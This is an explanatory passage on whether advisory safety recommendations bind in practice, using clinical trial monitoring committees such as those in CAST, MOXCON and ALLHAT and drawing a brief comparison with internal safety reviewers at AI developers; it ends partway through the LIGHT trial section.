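# Advisory safety recommendations in clinical trials and AI development, and what makes them binding in practice

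## What does it mean for a safety recommendation to be advisory?

A safety recommendation is advisory when whoever receives it may legally reject it. Many organisations that do dangerous work ask experts whether it is safe enough to continue, but leave the decision to someone else. Some medical research has worked this way since the 1960s. A company testing a new drug on patients often appoints a committee of outside experts to watch the results as they come in. The committee can advise the company to stop the trial but cannot force it to. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently adopted a similar arrangement, in which internal reviewers assess the dangers of a new model and executives decide whether to release it.

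The usual claim is that companies almost never override the medical committees, meaning that they almost never decide to act against a safety recommendation. If so, the committees' advice is binding in practice although not in law, and something other than their formal authority must explain why. It is much less clear whether AI reviewers' advice is similarly binding in practice.

### Watching a trial while it runs

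In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group receives the treatment being tested, and another, the control group, receives an existing treatment or a placebo (an inert imitation of the drug). Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance probably comes from the treatment. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial and takes legal responsibility for it.

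Many trials are also blinded, meaning that neither the participants nor their doctors know who is receiving what. The sponsor normally does not see results for each treatment group (unblinded data) while the trial runs either. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018) explain why in *Data Monitoring Committees*. Early results are unreliable, and once they leak, people prejudge the outcome, so fewer patients enrol and those already in the trial stop following the treatment or drop out. A sponsor that had seen the results would also struggle to change the trial's design for an unrelated reason, because outsiders would suspect it of chasing a good result.

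But blinding also makes some harms harder to detect. Suppose a drug for heart patients causes heart attacks. Each heart attack looks like the disease taking its course, so no doctor at any one hospital could tell that the drug was to blame. The harm appears only when somebody compares the number of heart attacks in the treated and control groups. The monitoring committee makes this comparison. Some trials call it a data monitoring committee (DMC) and others a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB). The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the committee's job in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024): people with relevant expertise review the accumulating data at regular intervals and recommend to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop the trial.

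The idea of a formal committee goes back to the Greenberg report of 1967, in which outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, proposed one for large trials. According to FDA's earlier guidance, from 2006, the advisers thought somebody had to watch the interim results for the participants' sake, and doubted that people closely involved in designing and running a trial could judge those results objectively.

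Each time the committee looks at the accumulating data, it risks seeing a difference between the groups that is only due to chance. Statisticians therefore set thresholds in advance, beyond which a difference is hard to put down to luck. FDA notes that the threshold for harm is usually lower than the one for benefit, since it takes less proof to justify stopping a trial that seems to be hurting people. The committee also has to weigh harm against benefit. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a drug against blood clots, which will cause some bleeding. A committee that saw only the bleeding data, and not the data on the clots and deaths the drug might be preventing, would get a lopsided view of its safety.

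### What the committee can recommend, and who decides

FDA describes four kinds of recommendation that may follow a review:

- Continue the trial as designed. This is the most frequent one.
- Continue with changes, such as excluding patients at particular risk, lowering the dose, dropping one of several treatment groups, or warning participants of a newly discovered danger.
- Suspend enrolment or treatment for a time, until the people running the trial have cleared up some uncertainty.
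- Stop, because the drug does harm, because it clearly works, or because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of showing that it works.

FDA states that "the sponsor decides whether to accept recommendations to discontinue a trial". The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards, takes the same position in its guideline on good clinical practice, under which the committee makes recommendations to the sponsor. A sponsor may hire other firms to do its work, but it remains ultimately responsible for participants' safety.

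The sponsor's control begins before the committee makes any recommendation. US regulations require the sponsor to have a committee only for emergency research that an ethics board has allowed to proceed without every participant's informed consent. FDA "strongly recommends" a committee wherever participants risk death or serious illness, but it explains that "should" in its guidance means "suggested or recommended, but not required". Government funders such as NIH have been stricter about some of the trials they pay for. The sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up, generally picks the committee's members. The sponsor may also draft the charter that sets what they can see and recommend.

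The sponsor can choose its adviser, help write the adviser's terms and reject the advice, but it normally cannot look at the data itself. Even when a committee wants a trial changed, FDA recommends that it give the sponsor only the minimum data needed for a reasonable decision, because the trial may continue.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra, premature heartbeats, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors were prescribing drugs that suppressed the extra beats very well, including encainide and flecainide, in the widespread belief that this would save lives. No trial had shown that it did, so the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. CAST was planned to enrol 4,400 patients and compare encainide,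 flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, with placebo.

In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman describe how the trial's monitoring board set its statistical boundaries. The investigators had designed the trial to test only whether the drugs helped, partly because they thought no board would let a trial run long enough to prove harm. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the board asked for stronger proof of benefit, cutting the accepted risk of a false positive from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and added a matching boundary for harm. It called the harm boundary "advisory" because it did not want to be bound by a statistical threshold.

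The board also chose to stay partly blinded. Its tables compared "Drug X" with "Drug Y", and the board did not know which was the placebo, though it could find out at any time. In September 1988 it saw 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X, the placebo, and 19 among 571 on Y, the active treatment. Those 22 deaths were only about 5 per cent of the number the designers expected over the whole trial. The board thought this too few to act on, remained blinded and agreed to meet again in six months.

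The trend then got worse, and the centre that handled the data alerted NHLBI in late January 1989. NHLBI saw unblinded tables on 13 February, and the board learned which group was which in a conference call on 2 March. The board asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search of the hospitals for unreported deaths, then met on 16 and 17 April to review the results. By then 56 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 on the matching placebos. The board recommended dropping both drugs. NHLBI heard the same day and the lead investigators the day after, and that part of the trial ended.

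The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) lists 730 and 725 patients in the two groups, which makes the death rates 7.7 and 3.0 per cent. The risk of dying was about two and a half times as high on the drugs (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.5). *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the finding became public.

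The same board moved more slowly on moricizine. In April 1989 it advised continuing with a redesigned trial because the few deaths so far slightly favoured the drug. Two years later it saw 12 sudden deaths in one arm against 3 in the other during the two-week introductory phase, unblinded itself, and voted to continue for another three months. In July 1991, when the count had reached 15 against 3, it recommended stopping, and the trial stopped.

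Fleming and colleagues write that the board "promptly recommended" stopping the trial of the first two drugs once it had the unblinded figures, and they suspect that the coded tables had delayed it before then. "Promptly" is fair, though the board spent about six weeks checking first. It is also less clear than it seems that the board missed a chance to stop at its September meeting. DeMets and Friedman (DeMets is an author of both accounts) point out that the deaths reported by then, 3 against 19, would have crossed the boundary for harm. But the hospitals had not yet reported every death, and the full count at that date, 10 against 22, would not have crossed it. A board that had bound itself to the boundary might have stopped the trial and then seen the evidence for stopping weaken. NHLBI's later monitoring policy (2011) encourages boards to review unmasked data, and calls for rigorous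 stopping rules in the charter of any board that prefers to stay masked for a while.

CAST is an easy test of whether advice binds, because the sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell and had seen unblinded figures more than two weeks before the board did. The companies that made encainide and flecainide had a lot to lose, but they did not make the decision. A company that sponsors a trial of its own product, and first hears of a danger from its committee, faces a much harder decision.

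### Reviewers at AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what safeguards they require before release. An internal review body may then judge whether the test results and safeguards are good enough and advise the company's leadership. OpenAI has called its own the Safety Advisory Group. The leadership decides, though in some cases the board of directors may overrule it. This arrangement resembles the one between a monitoring committee and a trial sponsor, with two differences. Internal reviewers generally work for the company they advise, whereas FDA wants committee members to have no continuing financial tie to a commercial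 sponsor beyond their fee. An AI company's leadership can also read the test results directly, because there is no equivalent of blinding to prevent it.

### What the word leaves open

Calling a safety recommendation advisory specifies only who may decide whether to follow it. It doesn't imply that the decider need not reply to the advice, or that little will happen if the decider refuses it, though people tend to assume both.

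The person or body who may decide is usually the easiest of these to look up, because a charter or protocol will name them. They need not be the sponsor's management. In *Rationale and design of EXPLORE*, the protocol of a trial on reopening blocked coronary arteries, the monitoring board may recommend changing or stopping the study, but the trial's executive committee makes the final decision. The boards that NHLBI appoints today advise the institute's Director.

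Sponsors that are equally free to refuse a recommendation can have different duties to reply, from none at all to explaining every refusal in writing. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment*, the protocol of a trial of group visits on planning future medical care, gives its board a purely advisory role but makes the lead investigator responsible for responding to every recommendation. Where a research institution has appointed its own board, NHLBI goes further, requiring the investigators to send their follow-up plans to the board and to NHLBI's staff, and to ensure that a summary of the recommendations reaches each ethics board involved. These requirements don't change who decides, but they keep anyone from quietly ignoring an unwelcome recommendation, because somebody has to write down what they will do about it and somebody else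 will read it.

A sponsor that is thinking of refusing a monitoring committee's recommendation also has to consider how outsiders might respond. FDA can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a drug trial. The ethics board that must approve research on people, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, can withdraw its approval. Injured participants may sue. None of them has to agree with the committee, and they may never hear of a particular dispute. Still, each is a possible backstop, an outside power that can undo an override or impose consequences for it.

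A company's duty to answer a recommendation is separate from what happens if it refuses to follow one. An AI company could promise its reviewers a written reply to every recommendation and still lose nothing by rejecting them all. A drug company might owe its committee no reply but be unable to refuse in practice, because the regulator would suspend the trial as soon as it found out. Formally, the reviewers are advisory in both cases, and the company makes the decision.

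## How often do trial sponsors follow their monitoring committees?

Nobody seems to have measured how often sponsors follow their monitoring committees. Committee members and the people who appoint them both say that sponsors accept the advice. A few detailed case histories mostly support this when the advice was to stop a harmful treatment. Sponsors have been more willing to continue when the committee's only concern was that the treatment would not work.

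### What people in the field report

The most relevant survey comes from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership of regulators, drug companies, universities and patient groups. The slides from CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees Project Expert Meeting* (2015) describe an anonymous online questionnaire that ran from 24 October to 1 December 2014. CTTI invited its members and other contacts, advertised in LinkedIn groups and let people forward the invitation. It did not know how many people had seen the invitation, so it could not calculate a response rate. The respondents were 76 committee members, 52 people on the organising side, and 15 from the statistical centres that prepare committees' reports. CTTI then held six focus groups with a total of 42 people, including committee members, sponsors, FDA staff and members of ethics boards.

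One of CTTI's "key messages" was that sponsors accept committees' recommendations, though it gave no count or percentage. Committee members also reported that they had not felt pressure to reach a particular decision, and that any pressure came from fellow members. The focus group of FDA and ethics-board staff was slightly more guarded, saying that the sponsor "usually" updates the trial's protocol as the committee recommends.

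This testimony has some value, because a committee member whose advice a sponsor had ignored would have little reason to hide it in an anonymous survey, and the two sides seem to agree. But the respondents volunteered, and "accepted" could cover advice that a sponsor took late or only in part. The questionnaire, which CTTI (2021) has since put online, also included an instruction not to name trials, sponsors or products. This protected confidentiality, but nobody can check the respondents' general impression against particular cases.

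Trial registry figures can't show how often sponsors follow their committees, because they don't include what any committee recommended. A trial completed against its committee's advice is counted the same way as one that never had a problem. CTTI's slides give figures for mid-stage and late-stage trials on the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, between 2007 and 2013. Sponsors terminated 21 per cent of the trials that had a committee and 12 per cent of those that did not. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* reports a similar pattern for trials in children, where 45.9 per cent of the trials that stopped prematurely had a committee, against 37.9 per cent of completed ones. These differences may not come from sponsors acting on advice to stop. Sponsors tend to appoint committees for the more dangerous trials, which would probably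 stop more often anyway, and trials also end because money or patients run out.

Other research on how committees work has not settled the question. Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005) carried out a large British project on committees, reported in *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*. A database summary of that work, *Ethical and behavioral issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005), lists empirical study of committees' decision-making among the research still to be done. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Hampton, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) examined how trial reports describe interim data and committees' advice, but a sponsor's published report is a poor source of evidence about advice the sponsor rejected.

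### Most advice is easy to follow

Even a complete count of accepted and rejected recommendations would be misleading, because most recommendations are to continue as planned. A typical recent example is *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol of a trial that tests whether some patients can safely stop taking antibiotics. The trial's monitoring committee met in May 2023 and October 2025 and recommended continuing both times. The people running the trial already wanted to continue, so their compliance is not evidence that the committee influenced them.

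To test whether a committee's advice binds a sponsor, one would have to count only the recommendations that the sponsor had some reason to resist. Suppose a committee recommends continuing a trial at its first nine meetings, then recommends stopping at the tenth because patients are dying. A sponsor that ignores the tenth recommendation has still followed 90 per cent of the committee's advice. There aren't many recommendations that sponsors have reason to resist. Participants in CTTI's focus groups thought it rare for a committee to trigger any change in a trial, and some took this as a sign that sponsors appoint too many committees.

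A single acceptance rate would also mix together recommendations made for different reasons. A sponsor that refuses to stop a harmful trial may cause deaths. Refusing to stop for futility, when a trial has little chance of success, may waste money and keep patients on a useless treatment, but it doesn't necessarily injure anyone. A company whose drug clearly works will often be glad to stop early and apply for approval.

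A sponsor might also have an excellent record of compliance because its committee expects resistance and asks for less than it wants. Committees' closed discussions are confidential, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

### Advice to stop for harm

*Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, describes nine trials in which a treatment appeared to do harm, including CAST. Eight ended earlier than planned. The exception was the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), a trial of hormone therapy whose board did not ask for a stop. The board saw an early excess of deaths from heart disease in the hormone group but voted to continue. The trend later reversed, and by the end the risk was almost identical in the two groups. When the number of blood clots crossed the boundary for harm, the board advised the trial's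 leaders to warn participants, change the protocol to reduce the danger and publish the finding, which they did in 1997.

Sponsors followed all eight recommendations to stop, but the nine trials come from a teaching collection and are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, eight out of eight would be statistically compatible with sponsors refusing as many as 30 per cent of such recommendations.

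In one of the eight trials, the Moxonidine Congestive Heart Failure Trial (MOXCON), the sponsors came closer to refusing their monitoring board's advice than the result alone suggests. MOXCON tested a drug that lowers a stress hormone in patients with heart failure. Its sponsors were two drug companies, Eli Lilly and Solvay, which makes it a harder test than CAST of whether sponsors follow such advice. The plan was to enrol about 4,500 patients and follow them until 724 had died. The board's five members later published an account of what happened (Pocock, Wilhelmsen and colleagues, 2004).

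The first patients joined in May 1998, and in October the board saw nothing alarming. On 2 February 1999 it saw 25 deaths on moxonidine and 14 on placebo, decided that the numbers were too small to judge, and agreed to review the data again before its next planned meeting in March. By 16 February there were 37 deaths on moxonidine and 20 on placebo, which crossed the trial's boundary for harm. That boundary was deliberately easy to cross. The board also looked at an earlier, smaller trial of the same drug, in which 10 of 230 patients on moxonidine had died and none of the 38 on placebo. That day it recommended stopping immediately and sent the essential data to the trial's executive committee.

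The trial did not stop immediately. The board's chairman proposed a joint meeting with the executive committee and the companies, and they met on 9 March. By then the death count was 46 against 25. The executive committee, which was responsible for the trial's scientific conduct, was reluctant to stop. Its members argued that fewer than a tenth of the planned deaths had occurred and that patients had been in the trial for less than four months on average. They also argued that an early excess of deaths might turn into a long-term benefit, as it sometimes does with surgery, and that if MOXCON stopped, probably no one would ever test the idea again. Pocock and colleagues add that people had put a lot of work into the trial and were disappointed.

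The meeting agreed on a compromise: the trial would stop "in its present form", enrolment would pause, and patients on the full dose would move to a lower one while the executive committee rewrote the protocol. The board would keep counting deaths every two weeks. But the companies' senior management had the final decision, and on 11 March they ended the trial outright. In the final count, 54 of the 990 patients on moxonidine had died, compared with 32 of the 943 on placebo.

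The MOXCON sponsors accepted the board's advice 23 days after the board gave it. Pocock and colleagues say that both committees thought the short delay appropriate, so it is hard to call this an override. But the trial had 1,639 patients on the day the board recommended stopping and more than 1,930 when it closed, so nearly 300 people entered after its monitors had advised ending it. A tally of accepted and rejected advice would record MOXCON as a success and would not show these late enrolments.

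The resistance came from the scientists on the executive committee, who argued for continuing the trial. The companies' managers, who might have been expected to defend their drug, took a more cautious course than the compromise the two committees had reached.

### When the committee itself is divided

A sponsor can override a committee only if the committee has made a recommendation. DeMets and colleagues write that split votes are very common when a committee considers stopping a trial, and that they put the sponsor in a difficult position. In three of their nine trials, a second committee was formally consulted before the final decision.

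One of these was the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT), which NHLBI sponsored to compare newer drugs for high blood pressure with chlorthalidone, an old and cheap one. The case history *Data Monitoring in the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment* describes the monitoring board's meeting of 6 January 2000, where the board faced a problem with doxazosin, one of the newer drugs. The trial's main question was how well the drugs prevented heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease. On that question, doxazosin was no better or worse than chlorthalidone and had about a 2 per cent chance of proving better by the end. Death rates were similar too, but patients on doxazosin were twice as likely to develop heart failure.

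The board voted unanimously to continue with the other drugs but split closely over doxazosin. Those who wanted to continue it doubted that the doctors' diagnoses of heart failure were reliable, suspected that late reports might change the picture, and were generally reluctant to stop part of a trial. With the chair's support, NHLBI asked a new panel of two physicians and a statistician for another opinion. The panel met on 21 January and judged the diagnoses sound. It concluded that the chance of showing a benefit was too small to justify continuing to expose patients to a higher risk of heart failure. On 24 January, NHLBI's director accepted a recommendation to stop doxazosin.

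Months before the board voted, NHLBI staff met the trial's statistical centre and steering committee chair to discuss how they might close the doxazosin group. Letters to investigators and participants were already in draft when the board met. This preparation was sensible, since thousands of patients would need another drug. But a sponsor that has seen the data, leans towards stopping and then appoints a second panel has more influence over the outcome than the phrase "accepted the recommendation" suggests.

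The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US programme of research on older women, included two trials of hormone therapy. The sponsor, NHLBI, stopped the trial of oestrogen plus progestin in July 2002, about three years early, on its board's unanimous recommendation (Anderson 2007). The other trial, of oestrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, continued, and NHLBI later made the decision on it without an agreed recommendation from the board.

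In late 2003 the board reviewed the oestrogen-alone data twice and could not agree. Some members wanted the women to stop taking their pills, while others would let them continue if the trial sent them a letter about the risk of stroke (Alving, 2004, *NIH Asks Participants in Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Study to Stop Study*). No result had crossed a stopping boundary, though the stroke result was approaching one. NIH consulted further advisers and on 2 February 2004 decided to stop, roughly a year before the planned end.

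Alving, who directed the programme, gave the reasons. Oestrogen did not seem to affect heart disease, the main question, and another year would probably not change that. It did seem to cause strokes, a risk NIH considered unacceptable for healthy women in a research study. The Women's Health Initiative Steering Committee's *Effects of Conjugated Equine Estrogen in Postmenopausal Women With Hysterectomy* (2004) gives the final figures as about 12 more strokes and 6 fewer hip fractures a year for every 10,000 women.

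Neither case should be counted as a sponsor defying its committee, and counting them as compliance would be almost as wrong. In both cases the sponsor was a public agency, as in CAST, and it chose the more cautious option. A company facing a divided board could just as easily have quoted the members who wanted to continue the trial.

### Advice to stop for futility

In the clearest refusal on record, Argos Therapeutics, a small US company, decided to continue its ADAPT trial after the monitoring committee recommended stopping it for futility. The trial tested adding a personalised immunotherapy to a standard drug in 462 patients with advanced kidney cancer. BioWorld (2017) reports that the committee made its recommendation in February 2017, after 217 deaths. Median survival was 27.7 months with the immunotherapy and 32.4 months without it.

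Argos argued that immunotherapies can take a long time to work, that more than half of the patients were alive and still in follow-up, and that the control group had lived about twice as long as the trial's designers had assumed. It also pointed to the patients who had joined first, among whom those on the immunotherapy appeared to live longer. But Argos chose that group after seeing the results, which makes this weak evidence. Mike King, a stock analyst on the company's conference call, doubted that the committee had overlooked these points. He asked how many trials had ever shown a benefit after a committee advised stopping so late, and said he knew of none.

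Argos also had little left to lose by continuing. Its shares had fallen by more than 90 per cent since the recommendation, and they rose by 53 per cent the day after the company explained why it was continuing. For a firm in that position, even a small chance that the committee was wrong can justify the expense of continuing. About 67 patients were still receiving the immunotherapy when the committee reviewed the trial, so the company was risking their welfare as well as its own money.

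OPTIMA is a less clear-cut case. Celsion, another small US company, was testing a heat-activated cancer drug in 554 patients with liver cancer. Its committee reviewed the data on 9 July 2020. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates with and without the drug, was 0.903 (1 would mean no difference). The trial's threshold for stopping was a ratio above 0.900. Celsion (2020) announced that the committee had advised it to "consider stopping" but had left the decision to the company because the result was so uncertain. The committee had no safety concerns. Enrolment had finished two years earlier, and Celsion had already paid most of the trial's costs.

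Celsion's chief executive said the company intended to follow the committee's advice. Three weeks later, Celsion's *Ongoing Analysis of Unblinded Study Data* (2020) announced that the company would keep following patients. Its main reason was that 26 consecutive deaths did not fit the pattern of the rest, and that without them the results looked much more like those of the earlier study on which it had based the trial. Excluding deaths in this way would improve the results of most disappointing trials. But Celsion also sent the data to NIH for independent analysis. In a letter to stockholders, Celsion (2021) reported that neither NIH nor an outside contractor had found any reason to continue, and the company ended follow-up in February 2021.

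Celsion didn't really reject the committee's recommendation in OPTIMA, since the committee had asked it only to consider stopping, and the company did consider it. The case shows how much discretion a softly worded recommendation can leave a sponsor. The committee's view prevailed seven months later, after Celsion had looked hard for a reason to disagree.

Two cases are too few to establish how often sponsors reject advice about futility, but they show that a company can do so openly, and explain its decision to investors, when nobody is alleging that the treatment is dangerous. Some trials raise both concerns. DeMets and colleagues note that futility was part of the case for stopping four of the nine trials of harmful treatments they discuss, including ALLHAT and MOXCON. Sponsors presumably find it much harder to reject advice based on both futility and harm than advice based on futility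 alone.

### Advice about early benefit

When a treatment seems to be working, it is often the committee that wants to continue after the statistics would permit a stop. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug, deaths were 24 per cent lower on the drug at the fourth interim analysis, which met the criterion for stopping. The committee let the trials continue, according to Applied Clinical Trials, and by the end the reduction had shrunk to 9 per cent. Pocock, a member of the MOXCON board, has written in the medical journal JAMA that large benefits seen in trials that stopped early often look smaller in later reports.

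When a committee recommends stopping a trial because the drug works, the company's compliance is weak evidence of the committee's authority, since the company usually welcomes that advice. Advice to wait and continue the trial is more demanding. The committee in CHARM gave this advice, and the trials continued.

### Disagreements that stay private

These cases all became public because someone chose to write about them. Argos and Celsion, both listed on Nasdaq, discussed their committees' advice with investors. The MOXCON board's members wrote their own account, with comments from the sponsors. A university or private company that rejected its committee's advice might leave no public trace.

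According to CTTI's summary of its meeting (2015), the experts there thought that little information about committees' practices was public, probably because members must keep information confidential even after a trial closes. Some also worried that regulators would never know if a sponsor decided not to act on a committee's advice. Some trials guard against this. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, requires the steering committee to tell the ethics board whenever it does not follow the monitoring committee's advice. This creates a record of each refusal, but the records sit in ethics boards' files, where researchers can't count them.

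A sponsor would probably find it harder to conceal a refusal to stop for harm than a refusal to stop for futility, because the trial's final results would eventually show the extra deaths, though that could take years. MOXCON's leaders had stopped when they should have and wanted to publish, yet the leading medical journals turned the paper down and the full results took more than three years to appear. A sponsor with something to hide would have less reason to publish quickly.

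There seems to be no public record of a sponsor refusing outright to follow advice to stop a trial for harm, though MOXCON's 23 days may be the closest case. This is some evidence for the usual claim that sponsors nearly always follow such advice, because knowingly continuing a lethal trial would cause a memorable scandal if anyone found out. The claim is reasonable, but there isn't enough evidence to put a percentage on it or to assume that sponsors follow the advice at once.

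## Why is it hard for a sponsor to disagree with its committee?

A sponsor that wants to reject its committee's advice usually lacks the evidence to argue against it. The law firm King & Spalding (2024), summarising FDA's draft guidance, notes that the committee is generally the only group that sees both safety and efficacy results by treatment group during a trial. Knowing less than the committee puts pressure on the sponsor to comply before any regulator or court gets involved.

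### Trusting the committee or looking at the results

Suppose a committee tells a company to stop a trial because its drug seems to be killing people, and the company suspects the deaths are a fluke. If the company refuses without seeing the figures, it risks patients' lives on a hunch. If it asks to see them and is convinced, looking does no harm, because the trial is about to end anyway. If it isn't convinced, it must run the rest of the trial knowing the results. Looking therefore causes problems mainly for a sponsor that goes on to disagree.

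Fleming and colleagues, reporting an expert panel's conclusions in 2017, argue that a sponsor that knows the results can't decide objectively on later changes to the trial, because it can usually tell whether a change makes the result it hopes for more likely. Leaks beyond the sponsor do more damage. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline on reporting trials whose design may change as data come in, warns that leaked results, or even speculation about them, can alter how doctors treat patients, report harms and judge outcomes. Regulators have doubted the conclusions of trials whose results leaked in this way.

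Sponsors sometimes see outcomes pooled across all the groups, which can hint at whether the treatment works. Fleming and colleagues imagine a cancer trial in which about 15 per cent of the control group is expected to survive for two years. If 25 per cent of all the patients were surviving, people would conclude that the drug worked, and if only 10 per cent were surviving, they would conclude that it didn't. Either conclusion could be wrong, since the trial may have enrolled healthier or sicker patients than expected. Pooled figures are an even worse basis for disputing a warning of harm. The 22 sudden deaths that the CAST board saw in September 1988 would have looked the same in a pooled table whether they were divided 19 to 3 or 11 to 11 between the groups.

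Committees have withheld results even from organisations with power over the trial. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a heart trial whose investigators wanted more money. Before agreeing, the funder asked for the trial's conditional power, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if the trial continued, given the outcomes so far. The board refused because this number depends on the difference between the groups and would have revealed the interim results. In RECOVERY, a large British trial of treatments for COVID-19, the national medicines regulator asked the committee several times either to suspend recruitment or to hand over death rates by treatment group. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, the committee kept to the principle that regulators should not see such analyses during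 a trial. It feared that a regulator with part of the data might close a treatment group too soon.

Looking at the results does less damage late in a trial. Celsion had already finished enrolling patients when it examined the OPTIMA data, so a leak could no longer discourage anyone from joining. Argos also received its committee's advice late. This timing may partly explain the known cases of companies resisting advice. A warning of harm tends to come earlier, when looking at the results would still put most of the trial at risk.

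### How a recommendation moves through Novo Nordisk

*A Sponsor's Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees* (Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), written by four employees of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, describes how a large sponsor receives a committee's advice. The company's committees usually have three to six members and meet two to four times a year. Each meeting begins with an open session, where company staff answer questions and only blinded data are discussed. The staff then leave, and the committee reviews the unblinded data in a closed session with statisticians from an outside firm. Immediately afterwards, the staff return to hear whether the committee recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The chair has 24 hours to provide a signed recommendation, so that the company can send it to health authorities and ethics boards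 where local rules require this.

If the committee recommends continuing, the company's safety committee, a group drawn from several departments, hears about it at its next regular meeting. The trial's own team normally makes minor logistical changes. If the committee wants to stop the trial, or make a major change because of a safety concern, the company's "qualified person for pharmacovigilance", who oversees the safety of its drugs, immediately contacts the committee or its chair to understand the concern. This person also considers whether patients in other trials of the same drug are in danger. The company's safety committee then makes the final decision, consulting the trial's steering committee if there is one. It may also decide that the company needs to see unblinded data.

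This procedure leaves the company legally free to refuse, but makes it hard to refuse quietly, because within a day there is a signed document that outsiders may be entitled to read. Novo Nordisk evidently worries about how they will read it. For committees that also judge whether a drug already works well enough to stop the trial, it has added a separate recommendation for stopping on those grounds, so that health authorities don't mistake the decision for a response to a safety problem. The procedure also lets the company question the chair about the committee's reasoning before deciding whether to look at the data, so a company that still disagrees afterwards can't easily claim that it misunderstood.

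Birck and colleagues describe the rules of their own employer, Novo Nordisk, and give no example of the safety committee disagreeing with a monitoring committee. Their account is good evidence of who is told what and when, but it doesn't show how the company would behave if a committee advised it to abandon a valuable drug.

### Records, doctors and journals

A written recommendation is harder to dismiss if it comes with reasons. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* (Klein, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) advises boards to keep minutes of what they reviewed, what they decided and why, and who dissented. It also tells sponsors not to try to override a board's recommendations. This advice has no legal force and is stricter than FDA's position, which leaves the decision to the sponsor. But it suggests that some people who work on trials now regard an override as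 interference rather than a normal use of the sponsor's authority.

Some protocols require the sponsor to give written reasons for not following its committee's advice. In PRECISe, a trial of high-protein feeding for intensive care patients, the sponsor makes the final decision, but if it doesn't follow the advice, it must send the ethics board both the advice and its reasons, according to *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*. Those reasons would be awkward to write, because the sponsor would have to either explain why it knew better than people who had seen the results or admit that it had seen them too.

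Sponsors also depend on doctors they don't employ. Hospital physicians have to keep enrolling patients and giving them the drug, and many would presumably hesitate if they learned that the trial's monitors had advised stopping. Large trials often have a steering committee of senior academics too. FDA's draft guidance says that steering committees should always be blinded to the results by group and should deal with the monitoring committee only in open sessions (Clinical Leader (2024)). Steering committee members may therefore hear of a recommendation to stop without seeing the figures behind it, much like the sponsor. They don't always side with the monitors, as the executive committee's reluctance to stop MOXCON showed. But a company that overrides its monitors and also loses its steering committee will struggle to find anyone reputable to run the trial.

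A sponsor that disagrees with its committee may also lose control of the published account. Academics often write up a trial's results, and their agreement with the sponsor may give them final say over the text. The MOXCON board published the date it recommended stopping the trial and the death counts for each meeting. A company that continued a trial against advice would have to expect a similar article that included the deaths after the recommendation.

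### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial's monitoring committee wanted the trial to continue and the interim results to stay secret, but the company obtained the results and used them, breaking that secrecy. This differs from a sponsor rejecting advice to stop a trial.

The LIGHT trial tested Contrave, a weight-loss pill that combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA had declined to approve Contrave because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and had required its maker, Orexigen Therapeutics, to test whether it caused heart attacks and strokes. The trial randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at 266 American centres to Contrave or placebo (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*). It was to run until 378 patients had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease.

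FDA agreed to a compromise that would let it approve Contrave before the trial ended. After about a quarter of the expected events, the monitoring committee would check whether the results ruled out a doubling of risk. If they did, FDA could approve the drug, and the trial would continue, with the early results kept confidential, until it could rule out a 40 per cent increase. A small team at the company would see the early results to apply for approval, and would take no further part in the trial. According to a blog of the medical journal NEJM (2015), this two-stage approach was first proposed by Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led LIGHT, and Thomas Fleming, who chaired its monitoring committee. Fleming is also the lead author of the 2017 and 2018 papers on monitoring committees, so his account of LIGHT comes from someone involved in the dispute.

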